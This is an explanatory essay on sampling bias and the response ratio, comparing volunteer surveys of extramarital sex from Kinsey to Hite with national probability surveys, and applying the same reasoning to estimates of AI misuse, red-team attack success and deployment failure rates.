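# Convenience Samples and Representative Samples: Surveys of Extramarital Sex and Estimates of AI Misuse

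## What a sample must do to give a trustworthy rate

A sample survey estimates how common something is in a large population by questioning a small part of it. American surveys of how many married people have had sex with someone other than their spouse have given very different answers. Between 1948 and 1987, surveys of volunteers gave figures from about 20 percent to 70 percent. Later surveys of randomly chosen households found roughly 15 to 25 percent. People who study artificial intelligence now face a similar problem when they estimate how often users ask a chatbot for harmful help and how often it gives a harmful answer. Their samples include attacks by hired testers, chats that users volunteer, prompts that have caused trouble before, and random draws from real conversations.

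The older surveys differ most on extramarital sex among wives. In 1987 Shere Hite reported, from questionnaires that volunteers sent in, that 70 percent of women married five years or more "are having sex outside ..." Smith's *Sex Counts* calls this perhaps her most widely cited figure. The General Social Survey, which interviews a national sample of American adults, found a much lower rate in 1994. Wiederman's *Extramarital sex* (1997) reports that 11.6 percent of the survey's 1,288 ever-married women said they had ever had extramarital sex, compared with 22.7 percent of 884 men. Nine later years of the same survey, pooled for a total of 13,030 respondents, gave similar rates of about 13 percent for women and 21 percent for men, according to the University of Colorado Boulder.

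Chance cannot explain the gap between the two rates, because with 1,288 women the margin of error is about two percentage points. Hite's figure leaves out women married less than five years, but that explains little of the gap. Even if only half of the women in the 1994 survey had been married five years, and that half had had all the affairs, the rate among them would be only 23 percent. A change in behaviour between 1987 and 1994 cannot explain the gap either, because a woman who had had an affair by 1987 had still had one in 1994. The remaining explanations are who got into each sample and what they said.

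### Populations, frames and samples

The population is the full set of people, conversations or responses that a rate describes. Prevalence is the share of that population with a given trait. Buitrago-Garcia, Salanti and Low (2022) stress in *Studies of prevalence* that prevalence must be reported for a specific point in time or a stated period.

Researchers almost never examine a whole population. They draw a sample from a sampling frame, the list or source that supplies the names, and whatever the frame omits cannot appear in the sample. Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues mention a Spanish survey of coronavirus antibodies whose frame left out care homes, which could have excluded around 6 percent of older people in Spain. If the virus had spread more widely in care homes than outside them, the survey's figure for older people was too low, however carefully its organisers sampled the remaining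 addresses.

In a probability sample, every member of the frame has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The chances need not be equal. A researcher can give the residents of a small region double the usual chance and then count each of them as half. A convenience sample consists of whoever or whatever is easy to reach or comes forward. Nobody knows each member's chance of being included, partly because volunteers decide for themselves whether to take part. *Report of the AAPOR Task Force on Non-Probability Sampling* (Baker, Brick and colleagues, 2013), a review for the American pollsters' association, includes in this category both panels of volunteers and shoppers whom interviewers stop in malls.

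A representative sample matches the population on the trait in question. Researchers usually try to get one by selecting people at random, but the people selected can decline to take part. In Bailey and Brick (2024), *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys*, a pair of briefings for a US government agency, Bailey therefore distinguishes a random contact survey, which chooses at random whom to approach, from a true random sample, in which the people who answer are themselves a random selection. His example is a poll by the well-regarded Pew Research Center, which contacted people at random. Its respondents still included too many people over 65, by ten percentage points, and too many with postgraduate degrees, by twelve. Brick views such surveys more favourably, citing several studies that found only small biases despite low response rates. Both can be right, because having too many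 graduates does little harm to an estimate of something unrelated to education.

Selection bias and reporting error can each make a prevalence estimate wrong. Selection bias occurs when the chance of entering the sample depends on the trait being measured. Reporting error occurs when people in the sample answer wrongly or are classified wrongly. Random selection protects against selection bias but not reporting error. If 15 percent of a population have had an affair, a third of those deny it and nobody falsely claims one, even a flawless random sample will give 10 percent. In AI research, a grader, often another language model, usually labels each conversation, and its mistakes are also reporting errors.

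If Hite's figure of 70 percent were right, about five in six unfaithful wives would have had to lie to the 1994 survey for it to find 11.6 percent. Some surely did lie, but selection bias can produce a gap this large even if every answer is true.

### The response ratio

Let p be the true share of the population with the trait. Suppose that people without it enter the sample with probability a, while people with it are k times likelier to enter, so that their probability is ka. The number k is the response ratio. From a population of N people, the sample will contain on average N × p × ka people with the trait and N × (1 − p) × a people without it. Divide the number with the trait by the total, and both N and a cancel:

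observed rate = pk / (pk + 1 − p)

When k is 1, the formula returns the true rate, p. The formula is simpler in odds, the share with the trait divided by the share without, because the observed odds are k times the true odds. A true rate of 15 percent means odds of 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. For the sample to show 50 percent (odds of 1), k must be about 5.7. For it to show 70 percent (odds of 2.33), k must be about 13. If the true rate is instead the General Social Survey's 11.6 percent, k must be nearly 18 for the sample to show Hite's 70 percent.

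| Response ratio k | Observed rate when the truth is 15% | Observed rate when the truth is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 15% | 1% |
| 2 | 26% | 2% |
| 3 | 35% | 2.9% |
| 5.7 | 50% | 5.4% |
| 13.2 | 70% | 11.8% |

The right-hand column matters for AI, where the rates of interest are often well below 1 percent. The sample overstates a rate that low by almost the full factor of k. For a common trait, the observed rate can be at most roughly a few times the true rate, because it cannot exceed 100 percent.

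A response ratio of 13 is more plausible when few people reply. If 5 percent of the people approached answer a survey, and 15 percent of those approached have the trait being measured, a k of 13 means that about 23 percent of those with the trait reply and just under 2 percent of everyone else. That is not hard to imagine for a long questionnaire about unhappy marriages. If 90 percent of people reply, k cannot be nearly that large. Even if everyone with the trait answers, a true 15 percent can appear as at most 16.7 percent. A high response rate therefore limits the possible error, while a low one allows k to be large but doesn't show that it is.

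Researchers can rarely measure k, because doing so requires knowing the true rate from another source. *Non-response bias in estimates of prevalence of club-based sport participation* (Harvey, Charity and colleagues, 2018) compares estimates from a 2010 telephone survey of 6,073 people in the Australian state of Victoria with the registers of four sports. For one sport, the survey implied 98,656 club players, but the register listed 47,301. Across the four sports, the survey estimates were 2.1 to 2.8 times the register counts, which corresponds to response ratios between about 2.1 and 2.9. Registers can miss players, but Harvey and colleagues think it unlikely that these missed half of them, and conclude that sporty people were more willing to talk to the interviewers. This happened even though the survey selected people at random and the subject embarrasses hardly anyone. Among people over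 50, the estimates were four to eight times the register counts, although those figures rest on no more than 17 players per sport.

The value of k can also change from one survey to the next, because it depends on where the invitation appears, how it describes the subject and how much work it asks for. In the 1980s the columnist Joyce Maynard asked her readers about affairs, and according to Time's *Sexes*, 800 of the 900 replies (89 percent) came from women who had been unfaithful. If the true rate among her readers was 15 percent, her k was about 45, against 13 for Hite on the same assumption. Two volunteer surveys can therefore give different rates even when the people they describe behave the same way. Surveys of chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection, show a similar pattern. Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues cite a review in which the surveys with the lowest response rates found the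 most infection, presumably because people at high risk were keener to take the test.

The bias can also run downward. In English hospitals during the pandemic, staff who feared they had caught the virus had a reason to volunteer for a testing study, which would push k above 1. Badly paid staff, who may have been more exposed and could not afford to stay at home after a positive result, had a reason to keep away, which would push k below 1. Because k depends on how a survey recruits, it is unsurprising when volunteer surveys disagree. Agreement between them is weak evidence, since two surveys that recruit in the same way may share a k. If k stays constant, a comparison between two years or two groups still gives the correct odds ratio, even though both rates are wrong.

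### What a larger sample does

The formula does not include the sample size. Sample size affects the margin of error, which measures how much a result would vary by chance if someone repeated the same procedure. For a rate near 50 percent, the margin is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of replies. With a true rate of 15 percent and a k of 5.7, as before, a thousand replies give 50 percent, plus or minus 3 points, and a hundred thousand give 50 percent, plus or minus 0.3 points. The second survey is ten times as precise, but both results are 35 points too high, so anyone who reads the margin as a measure of accuracy will be misled more by the second survey than by the first.

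*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) gives a general rule that the error of a sample average equals the covariance between being in the sample and having the trait, divided by the fraction of the population in the sample. (Covariance measures how far two things go together; it is zero when they are unrelated.) For a yes-or-no trait, this rule gives the same observed rate as the response-ratio formula. In Meng's example, exactly half the voters support a candidate, and pollsters hear from 1 percent of the electorate. If supporters are only a tenth of a percentage point less likely to respond than other voters, about 0.95 percent of supporters answer, compared with 1.05 percent of the others. Then k is 0.9, and the poll shows 47.5 percent support instead of 50. In an electorate the size of America's, the sample would include about 2.3 million people, but Meng calculates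 that it would be only as accurate as a simple random sample of 400.

Something similar happened in India in 2021. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys' estimates of the share of adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine with figures from the official vaccination portal. The estimates from the larger survey, with a median of 25,000 respondents, were too high by 37 percentage points on average, while those from the smaller survey, with 2,700, were too high by 14.

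Meng's rule assumes that every answer is accurate. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to critics who had used his framework to judge large surveys, objects that the framework omits survey errors other than sampling bias. The response ratio has the same limit, because it describes only how selection distorts the rate when people answer honestly. Lying is a separate source of error.

### Misuse, attack success and failure

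Discussions of AI safety often conflate three rates with different denominators. The misuse rate is the share of real use in which a person seeks harmful help, whether or not the system gives it. The attack success rate comes from red-teaming, which means trying to make an AI system produce harmful or forbidden output in order to find its weaknesses. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines this rate as the fraction of attacks that a judge, human or automated, counts as successful. The failure rate is the share of a system's responses in real use that break its rules or cause the harm in question.

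Suppose a chatbot holds a million conversations, and the user makes a harmful attempt in a thousand of them. The misuse rate is 0.1 percent. If 20 percent of those attempts succeed, 200 conversations end in harmful help, and the failure rate from attempts is 0.02 percent of all conversations. A test made up only of attempts gives a failure rate of 20 percent, a thousand times as high. That figure correctly measures how often attempts succeed, and it would be the right one for deciding whether a new safeguard works better than the old one, but it doesn't measure how often people make attempts.

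Failures can also occur when nobody is attacking. If the same chatbot goes wrong in 0.05 percent of its ordinary conversations, say by giving dangerous medical advice to someone who asked an innocent question, that adds about 500 failures to the 200. The full relation is:

failure rate = (misuse rate × success rate of real attempts) + (1 − misuse rate) × rate of failure in ordinary use

The success rate in this equation must be the rate for real attempts. A red-teamer's attempts may be more skilful or cruder than those of actual users, so a laboratory attack success rate belongs in the equation only if the two kinds of attempt are similar. Multiplying a misuse rate from one source by a success rate from another may not give the failure rate of any actual system.

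*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes a way to measure a failure rate directly. The researchers object that the usual tests before a model's release draw on "a deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs", though they still want such tests for rare and severe dangers. They instead start from deployment traffic, the requests a system receives from its actual users. They sample user messages uniformly from past conversations, have the new model write the next response, and count how many responses break a rule.

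Even this sample came from an incomplete frame. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and from the programming interface through which other companies' software calls OpenAI's models. They say their estimates best describe the conversations that remained. People with bad intentions might well prefer temporary chats, which would put the response ratio for misuse in this frame below 1. A random draw from the remaining conversations cannot show whether they do.

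### Per what, and over how long

A rate must specify the period it covers. In the 1994 General Social Survey, 22.7 percent of the men and 11.6 percent of the women who had ever married reported having extramarital sex at some time in their lives, but only 4.1 percent of the men and 1.7 percent of the women reported it in the past year. The lifetime difference between men and women was statistically significant, but the past-year difference was not after Wiederman corrected for the number of tests he had run. Hite's questionnaire asked "Have you/are you having sex outside the relationship?", so a yes could refer to last week or to twenty years earlier.

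A rate also needs a unit, such as users or messages. Heise's news report *ChatGPT* gives two figures from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) for possible signs of psychosis or mania: about 0.07 percent of the users active in a week, and 0.01 percent of messages. Both figures describe the same traffic, but the rate per user is higher because a user counts after a single such message, however many ordinary messages they also send.

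The invented chatbot's failure rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per response, per conversation or per user. Suppose its million conversations average ten responses each, and each of the 200 successful attempts yields one harmful response. The failure rate from attempts is then 0.02 percent per conversation and 0.002 percent per response. If 100,000 people held those conversations and 150 of them obtained the harmful responses, the rate is 0.15 percent per user. A company that wanted to look safe would publish the rate per response, and a critic would publish the rate per user. The rate per user also rises as the period lengthens, even though the rate per response can stay the same, because each additional week gives more users a chance to obtain their first harmful response. Similarly, more people have "ever" had extramarital sex than have had it "in the past year".

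The unit also affects how researchers should draw the sample. Williams and colleagues picked messages at random, so a conversation with fifty user messages was fifty times as likely to supply one as a conversation with a single message. That is right for a rate per response. Reading the result as a rate per conversation would give the longer conversation a response ratio of fifty, and the figure would be too high if problems tend to develop in long conversations.

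Attack success rates also have a unit problem, because an "attempt" may be one try or hundreds. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one attack method got a single response to each harmful request, while its rival got 392 and counted as successful if the best one passed. A request that works on 1 percent of single tries has about a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392. They also took 160 requests from another study, which had reported that Meta's Llama 2 model complied with 31 percent of them on a single try. They gave the model each plain request fifty times, at a setting that makes its responses more varied, and got at least one response that counted as a success for 83 percent of the requests. They used no cleverer attack, but the judge and settings were not identical to the original study's, so repetition may not explain the whole difference.

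## Kinsey's interviews, 1938 to 1953

Alfred Kinsey, a zoologist at Indiana University, began collecting Americans' sexual histories in July 1938 because his students were asking him questions about sex that he could not answer from the scientific literature. His team published two books based on the interviews, one on men in 1948 and one on women in 1953. Writers still quote the books' estimates that half of married men had had extramarital sex, and that 26 percent of married women had done so by age 40. Both figures come from a convenience sample, and the figure for men is partly Kinsey's guess about what his interviewees had hidden.

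### How people entered the sample

Kinsey started with the students in his own classes and then took volunteers wherever he could find them. Many of the people he interviewed persuaded others to take part. He also interviewed men in prisons and other institutions, as well as male prostitutes. By the time of his first book, *Sexual Behavior in the Human Male* (Kinsey, 1948), he had about 12,000 histories. The book used those of 5,300 white men, who came from every state but mostly from the north-eastern quarter of the country. Kinsey acknowledged that he had too few factory workers and manual labourers and that his picture of rural people was "quite incomplete".

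The interviewers memorised their questions and wrote the answers in code so that nobody else could read them. They asked when a person had first done something rather than whether they had done it, which made denial harder. This was meant to reduce reporting error, but it could also have encouraged a few people to claim things they had not done.

Kinsey knew about random sampling and decided against it. In *Sexual Behavior in the Human Female* (1953, reprinted 1998), Kinsey, Pomeroy and colleagues explain that few Americans could discuss their sexual histories openly without risking social or legal trouble, so they could not use "the statistically ideal techniques". Kinsey expected that many people picked at random would refuse. He also wanted to study small groups, and a random sample of ordinary size would contain only a handful of people from each.

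To deal with the problem of volunteers, Kinsey tried to recruit what he called hundred percent groups. He chose groups formed for reasons unrelated to sex, such as a sorority or a law society, and tried to interview every member. If every member took part, those who had had affairs could not be overrepresented within the group. He won over the leader first, and the leader's example brought in the willing members. Others agreed once they did not have to be seen volunteering, and pressure from their friends brought in most of the rest. These groups supplied about a quarter of his histories.

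*Extracting Valid Sexological Findings from Severely Flawed and Biased Population Samples* (Brecher and Brecher, 1986) reports that Kinsey compared the hundred percent groups with his whole sample and got substantially the same results. This is evidence against a large volunteer effect within the groups he reached. But Kinsey could interview a group only if its leader agreed, and the comparison cannot show whether those groups resembled the ones that turned him away. Members who took part under pressure may also have been less frank than those who volunteered.

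To get a national figure, Kinsey planned to describe each segment of the population separately, then weight and combine the results. He thought he needed about 300 histories to understand any one group. *Sexual Behavior in the Human Male* lists twelve characteristics by which he wanted to divide people, including age, education, occupation and religion. Even with only two categories for each characteristic, that makes 4,096 groups, which would require 1.2 million histories. His target was 100,000, which he expected to take another twenty years, and in that first book he never divided the men by more than six characteristics at once. Even with enough histories from every group, weighting would have corrected only the mix of groups, not the tendency of some people within each group to volunteer.

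Removing prisoners from Kinsey's data changed at least one estimate less than critics had feared. In 1979 Paul Gebhard, who had worked with Kinsey and succeeded him as director of his institute, republished the data with Alan Johnson after removing the prison histories from the basic sample. The share of men with at least one homosexual experience fell only from 37 percent to 36.4 percent. For their book on women, Kinsey and his colleagues had already set aside 1,849 histories from what they called special groups, and used those of 5,940 white women.

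### Where the quoted rates come from

Writers cite Kinsey for two different pairs of figures on extramarital sex. Wiederman's *Extramarital sex* gives approximately a third of men and a fifth of women. The more familiar figures, half of men and 26 percent of women, come from other passages in the same two Kinsey books.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About a third of men | Men's book, p. 282 | Men who reported extramarital sex, probably within a given span of ages |
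| About half of men | Men's book, p. 585 | Kinsey's estimate for the whole of married life, with an allowance for concealment |
| About a fifth of women | Women's book, p. 417 | Women who reported extramarital sex, on Wiederman's reading |
| 26 percent of women | Women's book, p. 416 | Women who reported extramarital sex by age 40 |

Kinsey suggested that about half of all married men have intercourse with someone other than their wives at some time while they are married. He based this figure on the shares of men who reported affairs at different ages, then allowed for men who had covered theirs up. Because the figure includes this correction, it is not directly comparable with an uncorrected rate from a later survey.

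The figure of one third is harder to interpret. Wiederman describes the figures on page 282 as lifetime prevalence and notes that they stayed remarkably stable across age groups, perhaps falling slightly among older men. Among the same men, the share who have ever had an affair cannot fall as they age. The figures could still be flat if older generations had been more faithful than younger ones, but the simpler explanation is that the table counts men who had an affair during each five-year span of age. In that case, more than a third must have had an affair at some point, unless the same men were unfaithful in every period.

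The amount of concealment Kinsey had to assume depends on whether a third was the lifetime rate or the rate in each period. If a third of men reported ever being unfaithful, one unfaithful man in three must have denied it for the true rate to be a half. If a third were unfaithful in each period, and only half of the unfaithful men in the second period had also been unfaithful in the first, the lifetime rate would reach a half after two periods without any concealment.

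The 26 percent for women is a cumulative rate, the share who had had extramarital sex by age 40. It is higher than the share having affairs at any one time, which was between one in ten and one in six for women from 26 to 50. It can also be higher than the share of all the wives interviewed who had ever had an affair, because the younger wives have had less time to have one. For example, if 60 percent of the wives in a sample are under 40, and 15 percent of those have had an affair compared with 26 percent of the older ones, the overall rate is about 19 percent. An effect like this probably explains Wiederman's figure of one fifth.

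Reports of Kinsey's figures soon dropped these qualifications. At least one newspaper report on the women's book gave 26 percent as the share of wives who have affairs "at some time during marriage". *Racial and Gender Differences in Extramarital Sex in the United States* adds "by age 40" to the estimate that half of married men had extramarital sex, though Kinsey's estimate for men had no age limit. The age seems to have come from the women's figure. Few who quote either number mention that Kinsey counted couples who had lived together for at least a year as married, which would raise the rate if those couples were less faithful than others.

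Kinsey was more cautious in his second book. When the book appeared, Time noted that he no longer tried to apply his findings to the whole country. Kinsey and colleagues wrote that it might describe behaviour typical of "no more than a portion, although probably not an inconsiderable portion" of white American women, so even they did not regard the 26 percent as a national rate.

If married people in the 1940s had behaved like those in the 1994 General Social Survey, a sample in which a third of men and a fifth of women reported extramarital sex would imply response ratios of about 1.7 and 1.9, compared with nearly 18 for Hite. But behavior may have changed. *Extramarital Sex*, a page from the American broadcaster PBS that shares its title with Wiederman's article, treats the drop from Kinsey's figures to those of a 1992 national survey as a genuine decline. It cites studies of marital adjustment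 between 1929 and 1950 that produced results similar to Kinsey's. This is some support, but such studies also tended to rely on couples willing to fill out questionnaires, so they could have shared his sample's bias.

### The statisticians' review

In 1950 the American Statistical Association appointed a committee of three leading statisticians, William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey, to appraise the methods of the men's book and advise the research council committee that supported Kinsey's work. *Statistical Problems of the Kinsey Report* (Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey, 1953) examined his interviewing, sampling and analysis, his checks on his own methods, and his conclusions. It also compared the book with earlier sex surveys.

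They thought it markedly better than those surveys and admired Kinsey's industry and thoroughness. Their main complaint, which Brecher and Brecher quote, was that the findings were "subject to systematic errors of unknown magnitude due to selective sampling". They also agreed with critics that many of the book's most provocative statements did not rest on data printed in it, and that Kinsey stated his conclusions too boldly.

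The committee objected that nobody could tell whether Kinsey's rates were too high or too low, and it had no better sample with which to check them. More interviews would not shrink a systematic error, and *Principles of Sampling* (Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey, 1954), an appendix to the committee's report, gave such errors special attention. The committee recommended that Kinsey start with a small probability sample and enlarge it step by step, so that he could use it to check the rest of his data.

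One member went further in conversation, saying he would gladly trade Kinsey's 18,000 histories for 100 from a probability sample, according to what Kinsey's co-author Wardell Pomeroy told Brecher in 1984. The trade makes some sense for estimating a single national rate. A random sample of 100 people, all of whom answered, would measure a rate of about a third to within roughly nine percentage points, which is more accurate than 18,000 histories if their bias is larger than that. But the smaller sample would be nearly useless for comparing groups such as rural and urban Catholics, and such comparisons were much of what Kinsey was after.

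Kinsey replied that people chosen at random would refuse, which is a good practical objection. But even a random sample with many refusals has an advantage, because the researcher knows how many people refused. Suppose 70 of 100 people chosen at random agree to an interview, all 70 answer truthfully, and 21 report an affair. The rate among all 100 must then be between 21 percent, if none of the refusers had an affair, and 51 percent, if all of them did. That range is wide, but Kinsey could not calculate even a wide range outside his hundred percent groups, because nobody knows how many people heard about the interviews and stayed away.

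### Early tests of volunteer bias

Two groups of researchers in the 1950s studied whether Kinsey's volunteers differed from other people, and reached different conclusions. The psychologist Abraham Maslow had given a self-esteem test to college students, some of whom then volunteered for interviews with Kinsey. Maslow and James Sakoda reported in 1952 that the volunteers had scored higher than the students who did not volunteer. Maslow's earlier work had linked high self-esteem to unconventional sexual behaviour, so they concluded that Kinsey's sample would overstate how common such behaviour was.

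This was evidence of the bias's likely direction, but it gave little indication of its size, because Maslow and Sakoda compared personalities and inferred the difference in behaviour. Such an indirect link can have a small effect. Suppose that half of the students have high self-esteem and are twice as likely to volunteer as the other half, and that 30 percent of the high self-esteem students have done some unconventional thing, compared with 20 percent of the others. The true rate is 25 percent, and the rate among volunteers would be just under 27 percent. The overstatement would be large only if the behaviour itself affected who volunteers, or if self-esteem were much more closely tied to both volunteering and the behaviour.

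*Sources of Sampling Bias in Sex Studies* (1957), published in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, tested behaviour more directly. It used data that the sociologists Ernest Burgess and Paul Wallin had gathered from 1,000 engaged couples, most of them college-educated city dwellers. After filling out a questionnaire about their engagement, some couples volunteered for an interview about sex like Kinsey's, while others refused to disclose anything sexual until they were married. Burgess and Wallin later followed up 666 couples who had married and were still available, and obtained detailed sexual information from all of them, including those who had earlier refused, whose answers are normally missing.

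The comparison covered premarital intercourse (with the future spouse and with others), strength of sexual desire, and orgasm among the women. Only one of seven differences between the volunteers and the 159 couples who had refused was statistically significant. Seven independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 30 percent of the time. Kinsey found his groups through organisations, so a second comparison tested whether members of organisations differed from non-members. None of its eleven differences was significant, and the test overall showed little bias from volunteering or from organisation membership.

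The comparison could have missed a moderate difference between volunteers and refusers. Even if all the remaining 507 couples had volunteered, a difference of less than about nine percentage points on a common behaviour would usually not have been statistically significant. The refusers were also unusually cooperative compared with the general public, since they had agreed to a long study of their engagement and later answered the questions about sex. People who would have refused any contact with researchers were missing from both groups. The couples had also married too recently for their answers to reveal much about affairs, which people have more reason to hide from an interviewer than sex with a fiancé.

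Later evidence has tended to support Maslow. In one experiment, researchers recruited 204 people for a study of sexuality and another 160 for what they presented as a study of personality, then gave both groups the same questionnaires. Those who had knowingly volunteered for sex research were more sexually experienced and more interested in variety. The 1957 result is still relevant because it concerned people deciding whether to give an interview of Kinsey's type. It makes a large bias unlikely among educated couples already taking part in research, but they were only a small part of the population Kinsey wanted to describe.

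### Brecher's defence of flawed samples

Edward Brecher, who had directed a survey of sex among older readers of *Consumer Reports*, thought the statisticians had judged Kinsey by the wrong standard. Brecher and Brecher concede that volunteer samples are unreliable for questions that begin "What proportion of". They argue that sex surveys mainly look for relationships between one thing and another, which they call linkages, and that finding these does not require a probability sample.

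They take medical research as their model. A team found a virus in joint tissue from 13 of 14 patients with rheumatoid arthritis and in none of 8 with osteoarthritis. The patients were those whose tissue happened to be available, but the result was still worth pursuing. After such a finding, researchers should look for the same relationship in groups as different from one another as possible, check whether more of one factor goes with more of the other, and rule out alternative explanations.

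Brecher did this with his 4,246 volunteers. Among married women, 95 percent of those in their fifties were sexually active, 89 percent of those in their sixties and 81 percent of those over 70. Married men showed a similar decline, and unmarried women a steeper one, from 88 percent to 50 percent. When he separated the healthy from the unhealthy, the decline remained in both groups, so failing health could not fully explain it. He points out that a random sample would not have ruled out failing health as the explanation.

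A fair comparison requires the same response ratio in both groups. His requirement that both groups volunteer under the same conditions does not quite ensure this, because an identical invitation can attract different sorts of people in different groups. Suppose that 15 percent of both churchgoers and non-churchgoers have had affairs. Churchgoers who have had affairs are no more likely to volunteer than those who have not, but non-churchgoers who have had affairs are three times as likely to volunteer as those who have not. The sample will then show affairs among 15 percent of churchgoers and 35 percent of non-churchgoers, suggesting a strong relationship between churchgoing and affairs that does not exist.

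Repeating the comparison in other regions or at other levels of education would not expose the mistake if unfaithful churchgoers were equally shy everywhere. Brecher argues that sampling flaws could no more have produced his orderly results than a monkey at a typewriter could have produced *Macbeth*. This argument counts against chance as an explanation, but a bias that operates the same way in every subgroup will also produce an orderly pattern.

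His conclusion about ageing probably still holds. For selection alone to produce the fall from 95 to 81 percent among wives, the ratio of sexually active women's response rate to inactive women's would have to be about four and a half times as high in their fifties as after 70. For unmarried women, it would have to be more than seven times as high. It is hard to see why, since a woman over 70 with no sex life seems at least as likely to ignore the questionnaire as a younger one. A difference of a few points would deserve much less confidence.

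Brecher also thinks that only a deliberately varied sample can supply enough people from small groups. He assumes that a probability sample gives every American an equal chance of selection, but the chances can differ. Cost and refusals are better reasons for giving up random selection than the need for variety.

To keep readers from treating his percentages as national rates, Brecher proposes replacing them with index numbers. He divides each group's percentage by that of the whole sample, so the 95 percent of wives in their fifties becomes 95/88, or 1.08. The index is still biased, however. Suppose that 10 percent of one group and 20 percent of another have had affairs, and that in both groups these people are five times as likely to volunteer as those who have not. The sample will show about 36 and 56 percent. The second group's true rate is twice the first's, but in the sample it is only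 1.6 times as high, and dividing both percentages by the same number doesn't change that ratio. The odds ratio between the two groups would be the same in the sample as in the population.

Brecher and Brecher say researchers should not publish proportions unless there is a genuine need for them, no better data exist, and the sample's defects are stated alongside. They defend Kinsey's figures for homosexuality on this ground, as a sounder basis for policy than the ignorance and myths that came before. In 1948, the same argument would have justified publishing his rates for extramarital sex. It does not make the rates accurate, and it no longer applied once national household surveys had asked the same question.

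## Magazine questionnaires and the Hite report

Kinsey's team spent fifteen years collecting about 18,000 sexual histories in person. In October 1974 *Redbook*, an American women's magazine, printed a questionnaire about sex for readers to mail in, and got about 100,000 replies. *Psychology Today* had done the same in July 1969, and *Cosmopolitan* did so in 1980.

The economist Ray Fair's *A Theory of Extramarital Affairs* (1978) gives the most detailed figures for the *Psychology Today* and *Redbook* surveys. Fair used the magazines' data to test a model of how married people divide their time between work, spouse and lover. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported *Redbook*'s own rates by religion. Wolfe's *The Cosmo Report* (reissued in 2014) is a book-length description of the replies to *Cosmopolitan*'s survey. Hunt's *Sexual Behavior in the 1970s* (1973) draws on a survey for the Playboy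 Foundation, which *Playboy* billed as the first major national survey since Kinsey.

| Survey | Who could answer | How they replied | Replies | Married men with affairs | Married women with affairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Psychology Today*, July 1969 (results 1970) | Readers | Mailed in a 101-question form | About 20,000, of which about 2,000 went onto computer tape | 27.2% in the past year (employed, first marriage) | 22.9% in the past year (employed, first marriage) |
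| Hunt for the Playboy Foundation, 1973–74 | Billed as a national survey | | | | |
| *Redbook*, October 1974 | Women readers | Mailed in an 81-question form | About 100,000, of which about 18,000 went onto tape | Women only | 26% to 31.1% ever, depending on religion; 32.2% ever (employed, first marriage) |
| *Cosmopolitan*, 1980 | Women readers | Answered a questionnaire, many adding letters | More than 100,000 | Women only | |

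*Psychology Today* asked how often readers had had extramarital intercourse in the past year, while *Redbook* asked about the whole of their married lives. *Psychology Today*'s rate for women, 22.9 percent, is therefore a more extreme result than *Redbook*'s 32.2 percent, even though it is lower.

Fair kept only employed people in their first marriage who had answered every question he needed, which left 601 *Psychology Today* readers and 6,366 *Redbook* readers. Leaving out the remarried probably lowered his rates. In the 1994 General Social Survey, according to Wiederman's *Extramarital sex*, 20.2 percent of women who had ever divorced or separated reported ever having an affair, compared with 7.6 percent of those who had not. Fair's 32.2 percent is therefore best compared with the 7.6 percent, and his 22.9 percent with the 1.3 percent of never-divorced wives who reported an affair in the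 past year.

If wives behaved the same way in both periods, those pairs of figures give a response ratio of nearly 6 for *Redbook* and about 23 for *Psychology Today*. The second ratio is very rough, because 1.3 percent of the 593 wives in that group is only eight people. Behaviour may also have changed between 1969 and 1994, and the magazines' readers were not a cross-section of American wives.

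Fair acknowledged that neither survey was likely to be a random sample of Americans. His model needed only that a person's chance of being in the data did not depend on how much time they spent on affairs, which means a response ratio of 1. He doubted that the bias from violating this assumption was very large, but he had no outside figure to check it against. Even if behaviour had changed a good deal by 1994, ratios of 6 and 23 suggest that he was too optimistic.

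### Who reads the magazine and who replies

Wiederman explains in *Extramarital Affairs* that reader surveys select people twice, first by who reads the magazine and then by which readers respond. Many of these questionnaires appeared in magazines with a more sexually oriented audience, such as *Playboy* and *Cosmopolitan*. Readers who had not done the things the questionnaire asked about were probably the least likely to fill it in, thinking "What's the point of wasting my time?"

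The two effects multiply, so even moderate biases can produce a large error. Suppose unfaithful wives are twice as likely as other wives to read a magazine, and unfaithful readers are three times as likely as other readers to reply. Unfaithful wives are then six times as likely as other wives to end up in the sample. If 15 percent of all wives are unfaithful, the rate is 26 percent among wives who read the magazine and 51 percent among those who reply.

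Persuading every reader to reply would remove only the second effect. The survey would then give the right rate for the magazine's readers, but they can still differ from the country's population. The *Redbook* women were mostly between 20 and 34, and 95 percent of them were white. The *Psychology Today* readers in Fair's data had, on average, slightly more education than a college degree. Not all such differences raise the rate, since young wives have had less time to have an affair.

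*Redbook* had a statistical firm analyse 18,349 of its replies. If the firm picked them at random, the other 80,000 would have added almost nothing, because they came from the same kinds of readers of the same magazine.

Comparisons within the sample can also mislead. JTA reported that 26 percent of Jewish wives, 26.7 percent of Catholic wives and 31.1 percent of Protestant wives had had extramarital sex. The analysis included roughly 680 Jewish women, so chance alone probably did not produce the five-point gap between Jews and Protestants. But even if the true rates were equal, a response ratio 28 percent higher among Protestants would produce the same gap. A difference of that size could easily arise from which women of each faith read *Redbook*, or from how freely they discussed sex with strangers.

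Wolfe considered whether *Cosmopolitan*'s readers were unusual and decided they were not. In *The Cosmo Report*, 21 percent of the women had first had intercourse by age 15, and she suspected the true figure for young American women was higher. Her best evidence was a 1973 study of 411 teenagers chosen to represent the country. By her account, half the girls in that study had had intercourse by 15.

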